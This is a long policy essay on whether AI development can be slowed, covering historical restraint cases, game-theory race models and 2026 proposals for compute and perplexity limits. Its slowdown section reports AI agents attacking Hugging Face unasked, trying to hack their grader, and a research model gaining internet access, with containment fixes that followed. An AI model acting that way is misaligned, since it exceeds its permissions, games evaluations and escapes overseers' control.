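After Scottish researchers cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning, and other governments took similar steps. In 1998 the physicist Richard Seed announced that he would clone a human anyway. "Cloning is inevitable," Seed wrote. "If I don't do it, someone else will." AI labs now make the same argument about AGI.

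Nobody cloned a human, and Karpf offers an explanation. Dolly took 277 attempts, so a human clone would have needed a well-equipped laboratory and a team working for years. Every member would have had to deceive the university's ethics board and risk being fired. Private investors had little interest in research so far from a product. The slow payoff that Mechanize's founders emphasize may also have discouraged human cloning, but it doesn't explain why so many people at the time were sure that somebody would do it.

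Restraint was less successful with heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. China later made it a crime to implant edited embryos. Nobody announced another such birth in the next several years, but the American startup Preventive raised about $30 million in 2025 to study whether embryo editing can be made safe.

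The two technologies differed mainly in cost. Gene editing had become cheap enough for one determined scientist with a small team. The punishment discouraged imitators, but it came after the three children had been born with edited genes. If AGI ever became as cheap to build, the law would face the same problem, and with superintelligence, punishing the first violation might come too late to prevent the harm.

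### Supersonic airliners and mirror bacteria

Concorde carried passengers faster than sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has offered a supersonic flight since. The US Congress stopped funding Boeing's rival aircraft in 1971, and two years later regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Violations would have been obvious, and only a few manufacturers could build such a plane. A partly developed airliner was worth almost nothing, so Congress could end Boeing's program by refusing to fund it.

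Supersonic passenger travel is a less clear case of restraint. Concorde burned far more fuel per passenger than ordinary jets, and only British Airways and Air France bought it. Noise rules removed some of the best routes, but supersonic travel might have failed even without them. President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban on supersonic flight over land in June 2025, and several companies are developing new supersonic aircraft.

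Mirror bacteria do not exist yet. The molecules of life are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite versions. Immune systems might fail to recognize them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including some who had been working toward mirror cells, wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They thought that creating one was at least a decade away. Nobody has found a use for living mirror bacteria that would justify the danger, and chemists can make mirror-image drugs without them.

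Biologists had done something similar in the 1970s, when they paused some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that they resumed under guidelines that still barred the most dangerous work, such as cloning toxin genes. In both cases the scientists acted before an industry depended on the research, which AI researchers can no longer do.

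### How frontier AI scores

The scores below are rough judgments.

| Technology | Gain to a defector | Would others notice? | Suppliers | Cost | Does partial progress pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Usually | Few | High | A little, as a hedge |
| Biological weapons | Small for a nuclear power | Rarely | Many | Moderate | Some, through medicine and defense |
| Human cloning and gene-edited babies | Small and slow | Only if someone talks | Many | High for cloning, low for editing | Yes, through animal cloning and gene therapy |
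| Supersonic airliners | Modest | Always | Very few | Very high | Hardly at all |
| Mirror bacteria | None known | Rarely | Few | High for now | Yes, through mirror-image drugs |
| Frontier AI | Large, perhaps decisive | Data centers yes, their use no | Very few | Very high | Yes, at every step |

AI looks most controllable when judged by its few suppliers and high cost. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) says that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. But the article argues that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. These are good reasons to expect chip controls to become less effective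 over time, but weaker reasons to expect them to fail in the next few years, when a frontier lab will still need enormous numbers of chips.

Robichaud points out that governments can locate large computing clusters but can't easily tell whether the work inside is harmful. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, was similarly hard to identify because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

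The rewards of partial progress are the main reason AI looks harder to hold back than earlier technologies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that past bans often covered technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI will probably be extremely useful, economically and militarily, well before development has to stop. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas similarly concluded that countries and companies found it easier to give up a technology unilaterally when development was long and uncertain, with nothing to sell along the way. It also helped if a single institution controlled the work or the public disliked it. Maas thought AI had these features weakly or not at all.

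But steady payoffs also mean that labs and countries would lose less by halting. According to an article in AI Frontiers, a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. Labs that stopped now could keep selling their current models, and a country slightly behind would not be helpless. That would change if superintelligence gave its first owner a lasting lead, which the article accepts is possible.

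### Why the historical record misleads

Lists of abandoned technologies are incomplete because most such projects are forgotten. Maas found several that few people now remember. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, planned a weapon with a yield of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, but it never got past the design stage. Soviet officials canceled OGAS, an early version of the internet. The weapons that governments did build are well known, so people tend to underestimate how often restraint succeeds. Maas has since gathered about 160 candidate cases, though he warned in a comment on LessWrong that many still needed much more analysis.

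The opposite mistake is to count a technology as held back when hardly anyone wanted it. Maas's essay attributes the decline of electric cars in early twentieth-century America to drivers who saw gasoline cars as more masculine. Poor batteries are at least as plausible a reason. If batteries were the reason, the decline is not evidence about whether people can resist a technology that works well.

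How often countries have held back from nuclear weapons depends on which countries are counted. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 183 (95%) have never built one, but most of those never tried. Of the 31 countries that Bleek found had explored the idea, 21 (68%) stopped short of a weapon. Of the 17 that launched a program, only seven (41%) stopped short, including Iraq, whose reactor Israel bombed. The last figure is the most relevant to AI because several labs launched their programs long ago, though it still describes individual countries, not the whole world.

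### Delayed for decades, or never built

None of these cases can show that a technology will never exist. Thirty years have passed since Dolly. If the chance of a human clone had been 10% in each of those years, the probability of having none by now would be only 4%. At 2% a year, that probability would be 55%. The record therefore contradicts Seed's confident prediction that somebody would soon clone a human, but it doesn't rule out a clone later this century.

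Examples of delayed technologies are much easier to find than examples of technologies stopped for good. Most countries that considered nuclear weapons have gone without them for decades, and regulators held up strep A vaccine trials for about thirty years. Grace thinks people who worry about AI often dismiss a delay as worthless if it can't last forever.

An agreement meant only to delay AI would have to specify when the delay ends, and this has few precedents. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined arms-control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear and biological weapons, and found none that sets conditions for the whole treaty to end. Most describe how a single country can leave.

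### What each side can fairly conclude

The best evidence that restraint is possible is that confident experts have been wrong about inevitability before. In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defense minister, wrote that no country able to build nuclear weapons had resisted the temptation. Dozens of countries have since resisted it without a world government. It helped that bombs require a few materials that can be controlled, and that allies made the bomb less necessary. AI also depends on a few suppliers that can be controlled, and far fewer organizations could build AGI today than could eventually have built a bomb.

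The best evidence on the other side is that the first country able to build a nuclear weapon did so. Nuclear weapons are the only technology in the table besides AI that promised a very large and immediate advantage, which is why Barnett and colleagues call them the true test. They also cite strong encryption, which the US government tried to restrict in the 1990s by classifying it as a munition. The effort collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet, and trained AI models can spread in the same way. Encryption differs from AI in that it needed only a programmer and an ordinary computer, so the government had no supply of special equipment to control.

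Some advocates of restraint claim more than the cases support. *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* acknowledges that its historical analogies are imperfect, but still concludes that they prove "inevitable" is a choice. The analogies do refute the idea that people build everything that is possible and useful. But the table includes no technology as valuable to its developers as AI that was stopped before anyone had built it, so the analogies don't show that rivals would jointly give up AI at that stage.

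A handful of cases also can't show how governments would act if they became convinced that superintelligence might kill everyone. Fear of nuclear weapons grew after people saw what happened at Hiroshima. Robichaud estimates that strong controls still took three decades and shocks such as India's 1974 test. Some forecasts of superintelligence would leave governments only a year or two to put controls in place.

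## Working out when it pays to race

People who doubt that rivals would jointly give up AI usually think that each would gain by breaking the agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence looked "extremely unstable" because the temptation to break out and win would be too great. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage to dispute it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help settle the dispute. It can show what a government would have to believe for racing to be its best choice, though it cannot predict what the government will do.

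### Two games with different answers

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the usual case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries, A and B. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If country B holds back, country A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, though they would get 3 each if both held back. Promising to hold back wouldn't change this, because each country would gain by breaking its promise.

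Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think that a race to superintelligence is a trust game instead, which other authors call a stag hunt or a coordination game. Their payoffs look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now do whatever it expects B to do. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is that both race. The trust game has a second equilibrium, in which both hold back, and both countries prefer it. With these payoffs, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 to each country instead of 10, that chance would have to be more than one in two.

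Katzke and Futerman derive the trust game from an assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power. If it could, a rival might go to war to stop it, a superintelligence that escaped control could defeat its makers, and whoever controlled it could overthrow their own government. They conclude that a non-negligible chance of any of these is enough to make both countries prefer restraint. That doesn't follow, because a country might accept a small risk for a big enough prize. In one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it builds.

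*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, calculates which game two countries are in. Each country chooses normal or accelerated development, and exactly one of them will build AGI first. The first gets A, and the other gets B. Their chances of being first are equal if they choose the same pace, but if only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. A country that accelerates while its rival holds back therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) and loses c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than the loss, and in a trust game if it is smaller.

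Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 20%. The gain is then 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so a cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a cost of 4 produces a trust game. Despite its title, the study leaves open which of these describes the United States and China. It also assumes that both countries incur the whole cost as soon as either accelerates. Once one has accelerated, the other can't avoid any of the cost by going slowly, so in this model neither country ever gains by holding back alone.

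Abraham and colleagues also studied a longer game in which the countries earn money from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. In this game, careful development can be stable even where a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided it earns enough more than rushing does in the meantime. With a cost of 1 in the example above, it would have to earn 0.16 more per period if AGI had a 10% chance of arriving in each period, and 1.4 more if the chance were 50%, so restraint gets harder as AGI gets closer. This route to restraint doesn't look promising, because labs today seem to earn more by releasing better models sooner. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) added dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and proliferation, and concluded that they could create conditions for cooperation.

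### Cutting corners to finish first

Unlike RAND's study, which sets the danger of racing in advance, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes it depend on how hard the teams compete. The paper's model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a number μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is at its maximum of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

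Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level s by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams, it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en).

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance rises to 80%, because a team with a one-in-five chance of winning has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous.

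Knowing about rivals' progress makes disaster more likely. If every team knows every team's capability, the chance of disaster rises to 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The leader takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is almost none when a rival is right behind. This knowledge matters more when skill counts for more. At μ = 4 with two teams, the risk is zero if neither knows any capability, even its own, 8% if each knows only its own, and 23% if both capabilities are public. Today's labs are probably closest to the public case, since each can test the others' products on the day of release. The model doesn't include agreements between teams, though, and rivals who had made one would need information to check that the others were keeping it.

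Adding teams occasionally reduces the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team rarely beats many others. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3% with two teams to 0.5% with five.

The teams accept such large risks partly because of how Armstrong and colleagues set the payoffs. At maximum enmity, a disaster is no worse for a team than losing. Few people who think superintelligence could kill everyone would say that losing the race is just as bad.

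### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changed that assumption. In its model, two countries each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause, and five quantities determine the result.

| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Δ | Capability gap: how far the leader is ahead | 0 if the countries are level |
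| W | Winner's advantage: how much better off the first to build superintelligence is than a rival who loses the race safely | 0 to 1 |
| C | Cost of losing control, compared with a benefit of 1 from winning safely | Can exceed 1 |
| σ | Technological uncertainty | Above 0 |
| s | Safety level: the chance that a winner keeps control | 1 for a pause, 0.85 for a race |

A country gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does. If the winner loses control, both countries get −C. When both make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

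P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where e is now the constant 2.718, not enmity. Two level countries have a 50% chance each. A country that races while its rival pauses gets a boost of B = (1 − s)/σ, which raises its chance of winning to P / (P + (1 − P)e^(−B)).

From these, Roussel and colleagues derive two thresholds for C. A country whose rival pauses should pause too if

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1.

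A country whose rival races should pause anyway if

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

In both formulas, P is the country's own chance of winning when both make the same choice.

If two evenly matched countries have s = 0.85, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the winner takes everything and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The thresholds are then about 1.59 and 8.86.

If the rival pauses, a country that also pauses has a 50% chance of a safe win and no risk of catastrophe. Racing would raise its chance of winning to 82%, but 15% of those wins would end in catastrophe, leaving a 69.5% chance of a safe win and a 12.3% chance of catastrophe. The extra 19.5 percentage points of safe victory do not justify that risk if catastrophe is more than about 1.59 times as bad as a safe win is good.

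If the rival races, pausing achieves much less. The risk of catastrophe is 15% when both countries race, and a country that pauses alone lowers it only to 12.3%, because the reckless rival will probably win. Pausing also cuts the country's own chance of a safe win from 42.5% to 18.2%. That 24.3-point loss is 8.86 times the 2.7-point reduction in risk, using unrounded figures. So even if a government thought losing control would be five times as bad as winning would be good, it would still be right to race against a rival that was racing.

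The same formulas show how much depends on each assumption.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | Risk from racing | Pause if the rival pauses, above C = | Pause even if the rival races, above C = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 15% | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 15% | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 5% | 2.93 | 5.16 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.58 | 21.27 |

With W = 0.7, a country that loses safely still gets 30% of what the winner gets. This makes losing less bad, so a milder catastrophe is enough to make a pause worthwhile. With more uncertainty, cutting corners is less likely to change who wins.

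When racing is riskier, a joint pause is easier to sustain but a lone pause is much harder. In the model, a country that accepts more risk also moves faster, so a country that pauses alone while its rival runs a 30% risk is almost certain to lose.

Roussel and colleagues sort situations into four "worlds". The evenly matched countries in the table's first row are in Preemption if C is below 1.59, and both race whatever they have promised. Between 1.59 and 8.86 they are in Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.86 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever it expects the other to do.

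The fourth world, Subversion, requires a leader and a laggard. At a gap of 0.2, the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both make the same choice. If it pauses while the laggard races, it still wins 62% of the time, so it pauses even if the laggard races once C exceeds 1.35. Racing while the leader pauses raises the laggard's chance from 12% to 38%, so the laggard keeps racing until C exceeds 3.56. Between those values, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

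In the Trust world, a country should pause if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. With the first row's assumptions, it needs to be at least 79% confident when C is 2, 48% when C is 3 and 20% when C is 5. Katzke and Futerman say that even checks that are far from perfect could make cooperation under an agreement possible. These figures support that claim if governments think losing control would be several times as bad as winning would be good, but not if they think it would be only slightly worse.

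### What the model leaves out

In this model, one country still reaches superintelligence safely even if both "pause". Roussel and colleagues call the policy a moratorium, but they have shown that careful development can be in a country's interest, not that a country would agree never to build superintelligence. They also describe σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but it measures how much luck decides the winner, because the two countries' chances of winning always add up to 100% in their formulas.

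The LessWrong post models a pause in which nobody builds superintelligence. Each side values winning as much as it fears losing, and a pause counts as zero. If losing control is k times as bad as winning is good, a joint pause is stable once the chance of losing control exceeds 1/(1 + k), which is 50% if k is 1, 10% if k is 9 and 1% if k is 99. Just above that threshold, pausing is the better choice for a country only if it is almost certain that its rival is pausing too. The confidence it needs falls as the risk rises. If k is 9 and the risk is 20%, it needs to be 44% sure.

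The threshold for this complete halt is 2.33 instead of 1.59, using Roussel and colleagues' measure of C and the same 15% risk. A halt is harder to sustain than careful development because anyone who breaks it alone is sure to finish first. The post also quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who points out that a country can hold nuclear weapons in reserve and retaliate after an attack. Nobody could retaliate against a rival that had secretly built a superintelligence and kept control of it. Only the fear of losing control would deter such a project, so the threshold matters only if the people in charge have that fear. Their interests may also differ from those of their countries. A reader of the post objected that an aging leader might hope superintelligence would let them live far longer.

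The 15% risk is also an assumption. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The respondents were giving opinions about a system nobody has built, and the table above shows how much the answer changes if the true risk is 5% or 30%.

In the model, two countries play only once, and each acts as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government facing an election every four years may not pursue the country's long-term interest, and they expect that more players would make restraint harder. The real race includes at least five American labs and several Chinese ones. The model also ends when one side wins. A real loser might still build its own superintelligence and lose control of it, in which case winning carefully would not remove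 the danger.

Roussel and colleagues think that governments' estimates of C are rising. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence shows that people now think a catastrophe is more likely, not that they think it would be worse. It also predates 2026, when President Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

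### How much the winner gains

Racing makes the most sense if the winner can dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that building AGI first would make this possible. If AI improves gradually, a country might need to be many steps ahead before its rivals' weapons stopped deterring it, and it would still have to manufacture new weapons in large numbers. Rivals could also steal its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where level five would stop the best-resourced state hackers. A desperate rival could sabotage or bomb the country's data centers.

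They admit that none of this is conclusive, because AI might strengthen a lab's defenses and recursive self-improvement could quickly open up a large lead. Theft and sabotage also do more than make racing less attractive. If a loser can steal the winner's model, the winner's advantage shrinks, but one more country then has a dangerous system.

In their payoff table, these doubts lower the reward for racing alone from 4 to 3, and the dangers of a race lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but it still never does worse than holding back. Racing gets the same 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. On those numbers, a country that sees any chance of its rival racing should race too. Their argument therefore also depends on holding back making a rival much less likely to race.

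*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds the risk of war to the risks of defeat and loss of control. A government might attack before its rival finished, and most advanced chips come from Taiwan, where a conflict is already possible. The paper also gives reasons to doubt that a race would lead to war, since leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to attack a nuclear power over a data center. Even a modest chance of war makes racing less attractive than the formulas of Roussel and colleagues suggest, because their model leaves out catastrophes that happen before anyone wins.

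Leonard Dung is an author of three of these papers, and two of his coauthors on the Roussel paper work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The papers' conclusions could still be right, and anyone can check the algebra, but their agreement should count for less than agreement among independent teams.

### Whether China is racing to superintelligence

In a trust game, what the United States should do depends on what it expects China to do. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." He thinks neither China's public rhetoric nor the available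 evidence on its investment supports the story.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that governments have invested relatively little in cutting-edge systems, that researchers still move between countries, and that many leading models are open-weight. A country that put winning above everything else would be unlikely to publish models its rivals could use. Abraham and colleagues cite reports that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

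However, in 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, used the announcement to argue that if America paused alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". The plan shows that a large Chinese company wants to build superintelligence, but not that the Chinese government has made this a national goal, just as OpenAI's plans don't show what the White House wants. Still, a race between companies can be dangerous even if no government directs it.

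The evidence that China is not racing also has gaps. Rendall and colleagues rely mostly on Western commentary and Chinese officials' public statements, and a secret program would leave few traces in either. Publishing models is also a sensible tactic for a company that is behind and wants customers, so it is weak evidence of what that company would do if it took the lead. According to the LessWrong post, President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, which at least suggests that China's top leaders are aware of the danger.

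On balance, the public record does not support a confident claim that China is in an all-out race to superintelligence. But it also does not show that China would hold back if the United States did. China has so far been following a leader that has not paused, and in the Subversion world, a leader's pause gives the laggard its best chance to win. Rendall and colleagues also warn that if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way, China may feel compelled to join it.

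## Checking whether a slowdown can be agreed and enforced

What China does depends partly on what the American labs do, so it matters whether those labs could slow down together and whether other countries could join them. A slowdown has six requirements. Enough powerful people must want it. They need a limit they can measure, a way to verify that everyone keeps to it, and control over the chips that anyone cheating would need. The agreement must also be legal and survive competition from countries and companies that never signed it.

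Some proposals from 2025 and 2026 would halt progress toward superintelligence until it is safe. Others would introduce pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance without stopping development. It is easier to persuade the labs to accept pacing, because they could keep releasing better models and earning money from them.

### Who wants a slowdown

In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute then drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to show what such a ban could look like. The institute concedes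 in the draft that the political will for it does not yet exist.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an industry-wide slowdown in early September 2026, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). On the same day, OpenAI reported that its AI agents were working 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

About a week later, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He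 thought an extra year or two of safety research, before models reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

*AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" and that Sam Altman told OpenAI's employees the company was considering slowing down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed within hours, according to the blogger Rod Trent (2026) in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*. Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei head four of the five American labs with the most compute.

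Labs can agree with an essay without changing what they do, so their actions are better evidence. OpenAI had already delayed the launch of its Astra model that month to strengthen its safeguards. From September 20 to October 1 it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also reviews a model before its staff may use it and again before release.

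The pause shows that a leading lab can stop its most important work for eleven days without ruining itself. But OpenAI paused to repair its own containment, not to slow the industry. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had the latest frontier model by early December.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf thinks the whole plan benefits Anthropic, but that depends on the kind of limit. A limit on the rate of progress would preserve the leader's advantage, while a fixed ceiling would let every follower catch up.

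Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that stopping or pausing AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that developers can build it safely. The first point is a good argument against stopping alone. The other two are reasons not to want a pause, but none of the three shows that a joint pause is infeasible. Pacing as Amodei describes it needs evaluators inside every lab, common limits on progress and some agreement with China, and a pause would need much the same arrangements. Governments that could hold every lab to half speed could probably make them all stop, although the labs would fight a full stop much harder.

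The US government is less willing than the labs' leaders to agree to a slowdown. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and their leaders want a bill, but Trump could veto it.

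### Limiting training compute

Many proposals would limit the compute used to train a model, measured in FLOP, the number of basic arithmetic operations. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. This is a strict limit, since DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

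Inspectors can estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they run, without needing to see the model. The treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If one H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly right for efficient training, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24.

However, a fixed compute limit gets looser over time, because better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose the compute required falls by two-thirds every year. A lab that never exceeded 10^24 FLOP could then match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. After three years it could build a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today, 27 times the limit. To hold capability constant, regulators would have to divide the threshold by three every year. In a little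 over four years it would fall to 10^22 FLOP, and they would have to police small runs that the treaty currently doesn't regulate.

The treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. This would be much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Researchers can sketch a new idea on a whiteboard, so inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

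Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a limit based on what the model can do. Before a model learns to hold a conversation or reason at length, its developers pretrain it to predict the next token in a huge body of text. They can then test it on text it has never seen. For each token, they note the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

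log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower scores are better.

OpenAI published the scores of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists a log-perplexity of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. Soon after OpenAI switched to the recent model, solutions to long-unsolved mathematical problems appeared one after another in a company chat. Pachocki expects more abilities that will change the field to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

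Under Pachocki's proposal, labs would promise not to go below an agreed score until their methods for understanding and monitoring AI reached a specified milestone. One milestone might be a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. The labs would then set the next limit. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they would also check one another's safety claims. Pachocki has not said what the first limit should be or when it should begin.

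The labs may not have long to decide. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward. Falling from 0.76 to between 0.70 and 0.68 would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one. The new rate is estimated from less than a year of models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact.

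Measuring perplexity solves part of the problem with compute limits, because perplexity falls when a better algorithm produces a better predictor from the same chips. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member who prefers perplexity to compute for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

The most serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure abilities that developers add after pretraining, such as reasoning through a problem in many steps. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart and have similar perplexity scores. A limit set at GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have permitted most of what OpenAI achieved before 2026.

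Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, used 19 open-weight models to estimate how fast AI would still progress under a limit on perplexity. Among models with the same log-perplexity, scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If closed models behave the same way, the limit would slow progress to about 52% of its current speed (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). It would probably slow progress less than that, because labs that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Ivanov adds that half speed might still be the right amount of slowdown.

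Labs could also cheat, since a limit would give them a reason to want bad test scores rather than the good ones they normally want. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z in the test a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite no matter how capable it is. Evaluators would have to look at how a lab trained its model as well as at the score.

OpenAI's numbers also can't be compared directly with another lab's, because labs use different test data and split text into tokens differently. A shared test could largely fix this. Ivanov adjusted for the differences in tokens and got much the same result from code, web text and other data. Mowshowitz has called on Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too.

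Deciding where to put the limit would be harder. No text is perfectly predictable, so there is some score that no model can beat, but nobody knows what it is. KIberblick warns that close to that score, a tiny improvement could mean a large jump in ability.

### Checking from inside the labs

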